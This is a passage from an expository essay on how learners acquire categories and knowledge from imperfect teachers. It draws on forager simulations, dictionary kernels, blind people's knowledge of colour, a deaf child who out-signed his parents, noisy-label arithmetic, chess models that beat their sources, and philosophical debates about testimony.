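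Each generation had 100 foragers. The 20 that did best left five offspring each, which started with slightly altered copies of the connections their parent had before it learned anything. For 200 generations, all the foragers learned when to eat and when to mark from the features of the mushrooms. Cangelosi and Harnad then added a second stage of life, in which the foragers had another 2,000 actions to learn when to return. One group learned this from the features. The other group no longer received the features and had to rely on another forager's calls, with EAT and MARK together as the cue to return.

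After ten generations of this, the 20 best hearsay learners correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms over ten runs of the simulation, and the 20 best trial-and-error learners to 44.1. In ten separate runs, Cangelosi and Harnad put 50 foragers of each sort into one population, and the hearsay learners took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations. Each forager had a world to itself, so the foragers didn't compete for mushrooms, only for a place among the 20 that reproduced.

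The hearsay learners had more help than the word "hearsay" suggests. The program corrected them after every action, as it did the other group. Their input was also cleaner, because the calls for one kind of mushroom never varied, whereas the other group had to learn to ignore three useless features. And they needed a neighbour who kept calling, while a girl who has heard about zebras can look for them alone. The simulation shows that it is easier to learn from names that somebody has already attached to the right things than from the things themselves, but not that one sentence can replace trial and error entirely.

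Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad's network comes closer to the zebra case. After they taught it to name shapes, it could learn a further category, "symmetric", from combinations of those names.

The forager simulation also suggests that a teacher may not need to have the category it helps a listener learn. A caller that knew only when to eat and when to mark could supply both calls without having the category of mushrooms worth returning to. The listener could learn that category from the two calls combined, although in the simulation it was also corrected by a program that already contained the right answers.

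Hearsay changed how the foragers represented the mushrooms internally. Cangelosi and Harnad measured the distance between mushrooms to return to and mushrooms only to eat in the network's hidden units. The average was 0.42 before any learning, 1.10 in foragers that learned to return by trial and error, and 1.25 in those that learned by hearsay. If people work in a similar way, learning a category from words might make its members look more distinct from those of other categories.

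Learning from hearsay doesn't always beat trial and error, because speaking can harm the speaker. Two students at Southampton, Emma Smith and Gianni Valenti, ran versions in which mushrooms were scarce and a forager that called out risked losing its mushroom to the listener. Trial and error did better in these versions, and the foragers stopped calling. Calling only to relatives worked better than calling to everyone.

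### Which words have to come first

Even the most successful hearsay learners had first learned when to eat and when to mark through direct experience of the mushrooms. Without that stage, the calls would have been noises unconnected to mushrooms. Cangelosi and Harnad compare words to a currency backed by gold. People can keep exchanging one token for another, but the tokens have value only if somebody can eventually exchange them for something that isn't a token. If people learned every category from a description, each description would depend on words learned from other descriptions, and nobody could start. Some categories must therefore be inborn or come from direct experience. That experience may include a teacher who points and corrects, so not every learner has to eat a harmful mushroom.

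The argument doesn't establish how many such categories there must be. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used dictionaries to estimate the number at about 1% of the words, in a two-step calculation. They began with two dictionaries for learners of English, Cambridge and Longman, which are supposed to define everything using 2,000 common words. Both dictionaries also used other words in their definitions and left some words undefined. The researchers therefore removed the undefined words and worked backwards from the definitions to find which words were actually needed.

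The first step is to remove every word that no definition uses, and to repeat this until no such words remain. Suppose a dictionary uses "zebra" only to define "zebroid", a cross between a zebra and another kind of horse, and doesn't use "zebroid" in any definition. "Zebroid" goes first, and then "zebra", which no longer helps to define anything. Removing these words is safe because a word that defines nothing can't be part of a circle of definitions. The remaining words are called the Kernel, and they can define everything that was removed.

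The second step is to find the smallest set of Kernel words that includes at least one word from every circle. Each word w gets a number x_w, which is 1 if the word is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The task is then to

minimize Σ_w x_w, subject to Σ_(w in c) x_w ≥ 1 for every circle c.

If "edible" and "poisonous" define each other, for example, then x_edible + x_poisonous must be at least 1. There are too many circles to list at the start, so the team added these conditions as needed. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. A standard optimizing program found exact answers for the two learners' dictionaries. For the two larger dictionaries, after several days of computing, the team had found only sets that were close to the smallest possible.

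| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

Most of the Kernel belongs to a large cluster, the Core, in which definitions lead from any word to any other. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) also reports that the Core can't define the rest of the dictionary by itself. Each of the smallest sets that can do so combines Core words with words from the small clusters around the Core. Core words tend to be common and learned early in childhood, and the words around the Core tend to be more concrete. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that people learn some of these words from direct experience.

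In principle, a reader who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 25,000 from definitions, but an actual reader would find this hard. Even someone who knew the whole Kernel would have to work through as many as nine layers of definitions to reach the most remote words in the Cambridge dictionary, and fourteen in Merriam-Webster. If each definition is only approximately right, errors could add up along the way. These results therefore don't show that a child learns 373 words by pointing and looks up the rest.

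### Blind children and the word "look"

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make an exception for new sensations, holding that a person has to see ochre, or smell something acetic, to know what those words refer to. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

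Psychologists have since tested this with people blind from birth. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes the language of young blind children, mostly that of a girl named Kelli. Asked to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. When an adult said she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When the adult then let her look at it, she felt it all over. She had worked out a meaning of "look" for her own actions that the sighted people around her didn't have in mind.

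At four, Kelli knew that physical objects have colours, that thoughts don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She did not make the mistake about colour that Locke predicted. She also understood that someone can look without seeing, and she could name the colours of a few familiar things, such as her golden dog, white milk and green grass. Kelli was one child, but studies of larger groups have found similar knowledge in adults.

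In a study published in 2019 by Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind and sighted adults judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs described seeing or giving off light. Both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief. They also distinguished flashing, which is intense and intermittent, from glowing, which is faint and steady. Blind people could learn part of this from their other senses, since sounds can also be brief or steady. But they still needed to hear others use "peek" and "glow" in ways that revealed what each word meant.

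Colour words have no counterpart in touch or hearing, yet many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to the *Consensus Paper* (2023) on abstract concepts. Blind people also learn some of the odder associations of colours. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

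### Furry hippos

Blind people could learn what things look like from descriptions, or they could infer it from other things they know. Someone who hears that a robin is a bird, for example, can infer that it has feathers and wings without anyone describing a robin. Kim and colleagues designed their study of animals to distinguish between these two explanations. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people recruited online. The participants in the laboratory read the names of animals on cards, in print or in Braille. Their tasks included sorting 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

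Kim and colleagues also measured how easily the sighted people could describe the piles they had sorted. Their index is higher when people describe a pile in few words and use the same words as each other. If blind people learn mainly from descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe.

| What people sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
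|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Instead, the two groups agreed least about colour, which was the easiest to describe. Sighted people put the zebra in a black-and-white pile with the panda, the skunk and the killer whale, but the blind group's sorting showed no such pile. Many blind participants had probably heard about the zebra's stripes, but that wasn't enough to produce a shared grouping.

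The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred the rest of what they knew. In a separate task, participants chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. Nearly all the blind participants gave pigeons feathers, but 30% gave elephants fur, and 50% gave hippos fur. It's unlikely that anyone had told them this, but a person would conclude it from knowing that hippos are mammals and that most mammals are furry. When asked about sharks, 55% of the blind participants chose scales, while most of the sighted chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are so fine that people rarely notice them.

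In a further task, blind and sighted people chose which of three animals differed most in shape. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, which lacks the long neck and legs of the other two. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Inferring an animal's traits from its kind also explains why blind and sighted people agreed more about broad classes than about particular animals. When ranking animals by size, both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently placed bears above cows. The two groups' average rankings were nearly the same, but individual blind people varied much more. Their agreement with the online ranking was about 50% on the measure used, compared with 81% for the sighted people in the laboratory.

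Locke had a different explanation for why shape would be easier to learn than colour. A blind person has felt round things, so hearing that a statue is round tells him something, but he can connect "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, and people may also mention the colours of animals less often than one would expect. But neither explanation accounts for the mistaken belief that hippos are furry.

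Animals seem to be a hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) also found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge and differ most about animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differed more in judging the similarity of birds or mammals than of places. It also notes that people who live close to nature rely less on how animals look and more on how they behave, so the difference may partly reflect how little city dwellers know about animals beyond their appearance.

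### Why two bananas have the same colour

What blind people know about the colours of everyday objects depends on whether they could have worked it out. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people to name the usual colours of things such as lemons, cars and stop signs, and to judge how likely two things of the same type were to be the same colour. Blind people were less likely to name the usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas are more likely to match than two cars, and gave coherent explanations of how things get their colours. They made the same sort of judgement about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them.

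In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults who had been blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object serve its purpose but does little for the other.

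Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for the fairy tale book and the candies, and the difference was the same size in both groups. Each group's estimates correlated closely with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be to the object (0.84 for the sighted and 0.82 for the blind). One sighted person said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person explained that colours catch a child's attention.

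Individual blind people's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people relied partly on memories of real objects. People can't infer every detail of an object from its purpose. They could infer that a school bus should be easy to see, but not that it should be yellow rather than orange. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, and they could only have learned this by being told.

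People who know such a fact may not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarizes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables correctly but ignored colour when sorting them into groups. A fact learned from others may stay isolated unless it helps to explain or predict something else.

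A woman blind from birth can know a lot about red and still be unable to tell a red shirt from a green one. Judged by what she can sort, she lacks the category, although she knows many of the connections between red and other concepts that sighted people use to reason about it. A talking colour detector, which reads out the colour of whatever she holds it against, would let her sort her shirts. She would need the device to identify each shirt's colour, but she would already know that red is closer to orange than to green.

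## Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon learned American Sign Language (ASL) from his parents, who often made mistakes in it, but at seven he signed it better than they did. *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) describes his case in detail. His parents were also deaf and had both learned ASL after age fifteen, and people who start that late usually keep making errors. Simon had no other source of ASL. His school didn't use it, and none of his classmates had deaf parents, according to *Examining Impoverished Input* (Bernath, 2007).

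Singleton and Newport tested Simon on ASL morphology, the system by which signers build a sign out of meaningful parts. A verb of motion, for example, has separate parts that show what sort of thing moved and how. They gave the same test to his parents and compared him with eight children whose parents were native signers. His parents got the parts of these verbs right about 70 to 75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. He did as well as the eight children on most of the parts, but not all.

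The test compared Simon's signing with native ASL, which he had never seen. He could come closer to it than his parents did because, for any given meaning, they usually used one form and their errors were scattered among others. Simon seems to have learned the form they used most and then used it nearly every time. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* that the parents' most frequent form was typically correct, but not always. Where it was wrong, using it nearly every time would have made Simon wrong more often than they were.

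Simon is only one child, but Austin and colleagues report that Newport's group has studied several others in his position, and that they too signed much more consistently than their parents.

One of Simon's achievements is harder to explain by frequency. A signer can change the movement of a verb such as "give" to show how many people receive something, to show how the action unfolds over time, or to do both at once. Bernath reports an earlier study by Newport in which Simon's mother combined the two changes correctly only 25% of the time and his father never did. Both preferred to use several signs instead. Simon combined the changes correctly every time. If he had copied what his parents did most often, he would have used several signs too. But his parents were reasonably good at making one change at a time, so he could have learned each change separately and combined them himself. Bernath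 thinks that children, but not adults, can reorganize a language in this way, and compares Simon with the younger signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language.

### When learners make a language more regular

Psychologists have invented small languages to find out when learners remove inconsistencies. In experiments published in 2005, Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults one of four languages in which a short, meaningless word sometimes followed a noun. The word appeared unpredictably, and how often it appeared differed between the languages. The adults used it about as often as they had heard it.

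When the main word of this sort followed 60% of the nouns, adults again matched the frequency, but most children adopted a rule and kept to it. The rule varied from child to child, and some children didn't choose the most common word, so they became more consistent than the teacher without becoming more accurate.

In *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) found that children almost always made inconsistent forms regular, but adults did so only when the inconsistency was very complex. Adults could also learn rare words perfectly well as long as each one appeared in its own consistent context.

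Austin and colleagues made the task easier for small children. They showed 28 children aged about five and six and 17 adults short films of puppet animals, each paired with a sentence in an invented language. In one version, nouns were followed at random by the word "ka" 67% of the time and "po" 33% of the time. Adults reproduced this split closely, but the children said "ka" about 90% of the time.

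In another version, "ka" and "po" were just as frequent as before, but each noun always took the same one. This time the children learned both words, which shows that they had dropped "po" in the first version because they could not predict when it would occur, not simply because it was rare. A child can therefore learn a rare word from a teacher who uses it consistently, but may drop it if the teacher uses it unpredictably.

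Older children behaved more like adults. Hudson Kam and Newport suggested that small children regularize because their memories are more limited, but experiments that overloaded adults' memories have had mixed results.

*When learners surpass their models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014) gives a simple model of a learner who improves on a source in this way. Suppose a learner has ten tokens and two boxes, one for each form of a word. Each time she hears a form, she moves a token from the other box into that form's box, unless all ten are already there. When she speaks, she chooses each form with a probability equal to its share of the tokens. If the source uses the correct form more than half the time, tokens enter its box more often than they leave, so most of them end up there.

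If the source uses the correct form with probability ν, and the learner has L tokens, then in the long run she uses the correct form with probability

P = 1 + (1/L) · [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)], where λ = ν/(1 − ν).

If a source is right 70% of the time, a learner with one token is also right 70% of the time, because she repeats the last form she heard. With ten tokens she is right about 93% of the time, and with twenty about 96%. Mandelshtam and Komarova prove that for any source that is right more than half the time, her accuracy approaches 100% as the number of tokens grows. More tokens also make her slower to change, since each example moves a smaller share of them.

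### Why random mistakes cancel out

The same thing can happen with categories. Suppose a grandfather with failing eyesight sorts fungi for his granddaughter. As in Harnad's example, he calls the edible ones "mushrooms" and the poisonous ones "toadstools". Write +1 for "toadstool" and −1 for "mushroom", and let y be the correct label. If he gives the wrong label with probability η, whatever the fungus is, then the average label for a fungus is

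E[label] = (1 − η) · y + η · (−y) = (1 − 2η) · y.

Suppose a teacher labels toadstools 1 and mushrooms −1, but is wrong 30% of the time. His average label is then 0.4 for a toadstool and −0.4 for a mushroom. These averages are closer to zero than they would be with perfect labels, but they have the right signs. A neural network that learned to predict the average label could therefore classify every fungus correctly by treating positive outputs as "toadstool" and negative ones as "mushroom".

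This works whenever η is below one half. At one half, the average is zero for everything, as it would be if the grandfather labelled by tossing a coin. Above one half, the average has the wrong sign. If he were wrong every time, his labels would be as useful as if he were right every time, provided his granddaughter found out and reversed them.

She doesn't need perfect averages either. Suppose he labels eleven fungi of the same kind, making each mistake independently of the others, and she accepts whichever label he gave more often. She goes wrong only if he mislabelled at least six of them. The probability that she is right is

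Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(11−k) ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are correct. So she is right about 92% of the time, although he is right only 70% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of labels and for worse teachers.

| Labels for one kind of fungus | Teacher right 70% of the time | Teacher right 50% of the time | Teacher right 40% of the time |
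|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 50% | 25% |
| 21 | 97% | 50% | 17% |

The last column matters even for good teachers, because people are rarely equally accurate about everything. The grandfather might be right about nine fungi in ten overall but only 40% of the time about one pale kind that he can't see well. His granddaughter would then be more accurate than him on most kinds but less accurate on the pale one.

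She also has to know which fungi to count together. No two fungi are exactly alike, so "eleven of the same kind" depends on what she notices. If she can see gills, rings and cups, she can count the labels separately for each combination of them. She will still group together kinds that differ only in something she can't detect, such as smell.

Finally, the mistakes have to be independent. If the grandfather has taught ten neighbours and they all repeat his verdict on a fungus, the girl gets eleven labels but is still right only 70% of the time.

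With more than two possible labels, a learner can come to favour the correct one even if the teacher uses it less than half the time, because the mistakes are split among the other labels. Mandelshtam and Komarova simulated a source that used three forms 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, and the learner came to favour the most common form.

### A teacher who calls every toadstool a mushroom

Suppose the grandmother sees well but has never learned that some fungi are poisonous. She calls every fungus a mushroom, including the toadstools. If nine-tenths of the fungi in her woods are edible, she is right 90% of the time, more often than the grandfather. But her granddaughter can't learn from her labels to recognize toadstools.

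To see why, let h be the share of toadstools that the teacher calls "toadstool", and f the share of edible mushrooms that she wrongly calls "toadstool". Hearing her say "mushroom" changes the odds that a fungus is a toadstool in this way:

odds after the label = odds before × (1 − h)/(1 − f).

The grandfather has h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so each time he says "mushroom", the odds of a toadstool fall to three-sevenths of what they were. The grandmother has h = 0 and f = 0, so each of her labels multiplies the odds by one, and even a thousand labels would leave them unchanged. Labels carry no information about the difference between mushrooms and toadstools whenever h and f are equal.

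The girl may not notice that anything is missing. The grandfather gives different names to fungi that look alike, which suggests that some of his labels are wrong. The grandmother never contradicts herself, so a learner who judged teachers by their consistency would trust her more.

The girl can still discover the difference in other ways. She may get sick, or she may notice on her own that the fungi her grandmother calls mushrooms fall into two groups, one with cups at the base and one without. She could then sort them, but she wouldn't know that one group is poisonous, and her groups might not match the edible and poisonous kinds. If they did match, she could learn which group to avoid from one reliable report of an illness.

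Another teacher could help if he made different mistakes from the grandmother's. If a neighbour can recognize toadstools even 70% of the time, his labels add information that hers lack. More teachers who had learned from her would add nothing.

The grandmother's labels may already distinguish the toadstools without her knowing it. Perhaps she has different names for fungi with and without a cup, which she uses only to decide how to clean them. She can then teach her granddaughter to recognize cups. If a doctor who has never looked closely at a fungus tells the girl that the ones with cups are dangerous, she can identify the toadstools in those woods, which neither teacher could do alone.

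### Chess models that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that only imitates people can play better chess than any of them. They trained separate models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about nine points in ten games. Each model read the moves as text and learned to predict what came next, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

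The models then played Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels. The two models trained on weaker players reached ratings of around 1500. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

The gain depended on how the researchers chose moves from the models' predictions. A model assigns a probability to every continuation, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves about as often as people played them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a perfect imitator at this temperature can't beat the best player it imitates, because it performs like the average of them all. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

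Suppose ten weak players face the same position, and four of them find the best move while the other six each make a different blunder. A model that copies each move as often as the players make it will play the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks their most common move will play the best move every time.

The vote also works with a single player. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who plays a random move with probability ρ and the best move otherwise. Suppose there are thirty legal moves, only one is best, and ρ is 0.6. The expert then plays the best move with probability 0.6/30 + 0.4 = 0.42 and each other move with probability 0.02. A model that always chooses the expert's most probable move therefore plays the best move every time.

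In the actual games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average and by more than five in some positions. So the model improved most in a fairly small number of positions, as we would expect if it was avoiding people's occasional blunders.

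Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its sources were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes, but that may not be true of a player rated 1500. They found less variety in the higher-rated group's moves, but they could measure this only in positions that came up many times, which left out most of the middle of the game. The explanation fits the label arithmetic, since a vote can't remove mistakes that most voters share, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

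The chess models show the effect of removing random errors. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability, but they relate the effect to cases in which a large model outperforms the smaller model that supplied its labels.

### Putting together what different people know

Removing random errors is one of three ways an imitator can surpass its sources, according to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). To study the three separately, the researchers invented a world of fictional people, countries and occupations, so that no model could already have read about it. They created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, had the experts write paragraphs, and trained language models on those paragraphs.

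Skill denoising is the removal of random errors. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while those who didn't gave many different ones.

Skill selection doesn't require most people to be right, or their errors to cancel out. Suppose that most gatherers believe a certain fungus is safe, but the few who know it is poisonous talk about it far more than the others do. A model trained on what everyone says may then learn the right answer. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

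E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the probability that an answer to it in the training data comes from that expert. In other words, the expert who does better on a question must also tend to be the one who answers it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's answers were nearly perfect. If those who didn't know a fact had written about it as often as those who did, this advantage would have disappeared.

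In skill generalization, nobody knows the answer, but different people know parts of it. One expert might know who composed an anthem, and another might know where that composer was born, but neither could say where the anthem's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. They tested it on two-step facts that required combining one expert's knowledge with another's.

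The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple method that guessed based on which words occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the figure to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the composer's name, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues say that writing down the step turns the task into one of selection, because at least one expert knew each step.

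Combining knowledge was much harder for these models than removing errors, even though they had learned nearly all the individual facts. But combining knowledge is the case most directly relevant to what a teacher must have. The girl who learned about cups from her grandmother and about their danger from the doctor also combined knowledge, and perhaps Simon did too when he made two changes to one verb.

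Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, and their three kinds of gain all require someone to know at least part of the answer. If nobody had ever noticed the cups on some fungi or linked any fungus to illness, no way of combining people's labels would separate toadstools from mushrooms.

### A bad teacher and one who lacks the category

The grandfather who is right 70% of the time has the category, though he applies it unreliably. He responds differently to toadstools and mushrooms, and his granddaughter learns from that difference. The grandmother responds to both the same way, so she lacks the category, even though she gives the correct label more often than he does in woods where most fungi are edible. A teacher's accuracy therefore can't show whether the teacher has a category.

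A much worse teacher than the grandfather can still be useful. Suppose an uncle calls nine in ten toadstools mushrooms but never calls an edible mushroom a toadstool, so that h is 0.1 and f is 0. A learner who took a majority vote of his labels would call everything a mushroom. But if she knows how he errs, a single "toadstool" label tells her that the kind is poisonous. If he labels fifty fungi of one kind and never says "toadstool", the odds that the kind is poisonous fall to 0.9^50 of what they were, or about one two-hundredth.

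To use the uncle's labels this way, the girl has to know that he makes only one kind of mistake, and she can't learn that from the labels alone. Someone has to check a few of them, or get sick from eating the fungi. A few checks would be enough to make the rest of the uncle's labels useful. In the grandmother's case, they would show only that some of the fungi she calls mushrooms are poisonous, and the girl would still need another source to learn which ones.

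Informative labels show only that somebody or something responded to the difference between things in the category and things outside it. The teacher may not have the category, because a teacher can copy labels, as a clerk might copy them from medical records.

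## Passing on knowledge and understanding one does not have

A clerk who cannot recognize a poisonous mushroom can still copy "poisonous" from medical records onto labels, and the word there means the same as when a mycologist uses it. He relies on other people to determine what it applies to. Nearly everyone uses some words this way and still teaches them to their children.

### Elms, beeches and gold

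The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was just a common tree that loses its leaves. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Since his ideas of the two trees were the same, they can't explain why his two words meant different things.

Putnam's explanation is that a community divides the work of using a word. Many people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few need to know how to test whether a ring is gold, and the others can ask those few when in doubt. He compares such a word to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

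Tyler Burge extended this from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that he has had it for years. Then he comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he would be right about his thigh. But Burge says that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word stands for something else. Only other people's use of the word differs between the two cases, so what he thinks must depend partly on them.

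*Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg 2007) says that Burge convinced most philosophers that people can think with a concept they haven't fully grasped. McKinsey is among those who still disagree, and says in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that the argument doesn't come close to showing what its proponents claim. Gareth Evans held that a speaker must be able to tell the thing she is thinking about from other things. Putnam rejected this principle, as *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* explains. Putnam could talk about elms but had to ask someone else which trees they were, so Evans's requirement seems too strong for talking about elms, but it is the right one for having the category.

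A man who, like Putnam, can't identify an elm can still teach his daughter the word "elm". If he tells her that there are elms in the park, she can repeat this, wonder how old they are, and ask a gardener to point them out. She has learned a word for elms, but she can't identify one until the gardener helps. In the same way, Burge's patient could teach his grandson a good deal about arthritis, along with one mistake that a doctor would have to correct. Both teachers pass on a word and some beliefs, but the pupil gets the category only if somebody else supplies it.

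### Words without experts

Putnam says that we could hardly use words like "elm" if nobody could recognize elms. This resembles the regress argument, with an expert at the end of the chain, although his most famous example doesn't involve an expert.

Putnam imagines a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. He argues that "water" on Earth nevertheless meant H₂O in 1750, as it does now, and that on the other planet it meant XYZ. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass, provided the glass contains what people around him usually call water. Chemists may take another fifty years to find out what makes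 two liquids the same, but their discovery doesn't change what the word meant.

A sample can therefore partly replace an expert. The Greeks and Romans imported a plant called silphium from North Africa and used it as a seasoning and a medicine. Pliny the Elder reports that the only stalk found in his lifetime went to the emperor Nero. Botanists today disagree about which species it was, so probably nobody can now recognize silphium. But they are disagreeing about a real plant, because the name goes back to people who cooked with it. A teacher can pass on the name with Pliny's description, and one of her pupils might eventually identify the plant.

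There is much less for a word to mean if there were never any experts or samples. Suppose villagers warn their children about a mushroom called the grey widow, which nobody has ever seen. The name can stand only for whatever fits the stories, and if the mushroom has a ring on its stem in one story but not in another, no one can find out which is right. A chain of deference has to end with something, but that can be a plant in a kitchen as well as a person who has the category.

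### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

So far the teacher has passed on words, but most teaching also involves telling people facts. Philosophers call passing on knowledge by telling "testimony". The common view is that a speaker can give a listener knowledge only if she has it herself. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) compares a speaker who doesn't know to a friend you are counting on to pay your bar bill who turns out to be as broke as you are.

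Messengers are an obvious exception, like the blind man who repeats a description of a zebra. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel imagine a father with laryngitis who gets his eight-year-old son to phone the internet provider. The boy repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father uses them to fix the router. A defender of the common view can reply that the boy isn't really testifying, because he is only relaying the call centre's words.

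The philosopher Jennifer Lackey therefore needed a speaker who was more than a messenger. Her example is Stella, who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds and believes on faith that the theory of evolution is false. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, writes careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey says they now know it, although Stella doesn't, since nobody can know something without believing it.

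The simplest reply is that the knowledge comes from the people who wrote Stella's books. Paul Faulkner argues that speakers can pass on what others know, as long as someone in the chain knows it. In Graham and Bachman's words, the knowledge "only skips a link". This reply may save the common view as an account of where knowledge starts. But it gives up the claim that matters to the transfer question, that the teacher herself has to know what she teaches.

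Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, tries to construct a case with no earlier knower either. His creationist teacher has studied fossils and is nearly an expert. On a field trip she finds one that proves ancient humans lived in the area, which nobody had known, and she tells her pupils so without believing it. If anyone then knows it, the pupils do. Burge answers that the knowledge was already there, spread over the whole chain, much as a group of mathematicians can produce a proof that none of them fully controls. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. They point out that we can learn something new from a scientific instrument that gives its readings in words, and nobody feels obliged to say that the instrument knew it.

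They also strengthen the example, because Graham's teacher is not a practising scientist. Three deeply religious physicists set out to show that a certain particle, whose existence would refute one of their beliefs, can't be found. One of them finds it. *Nature* sends his paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and get the same result. None of the three believes it, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her high-school physics class. It is a little hard to picture physicists who can find no fault in a result they have confirmed three times and still don't believe it. If such physicists are possible, though, a class can learn something that neither they nor Stella knew.

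Robert Audi and Sebastian Kletzl also argue that Lackey's pupils didn't learn from testimony in the ordinary way. According to Audi, if the children simply trust a teacher who would teach whatever the school told her to, they don't know, because they could easily have ended up with a falsehood; if they have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they do know, but partly through their own reasoning. Carter and Nickel object that by this standard almost nothing children learn in a classroom would count as learned from testimony. Kletzl suggests that Stella is really saying "according to the scientists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. But she doesn't state that qualification, and the children don't take her to be making it.

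Stella lacks only belief. She has the concepts, knows the evidence, and says what it supports. Bertha, another of Lackey's characters, lacks more. A brain lesion makes her lie consistently about the wild animals she sees, so that she reports every deer as a horse. A surgeon who can't remove the lesion secretly adds a second one that makes her mistake every deer for a horse. Now when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, tries to lie about it, and says "deer". Her friend Henry can learn from her which animals are in the woods, even though she is wrong about them herself, because her two faults cancel out and her words still vary with the animal in front of her.

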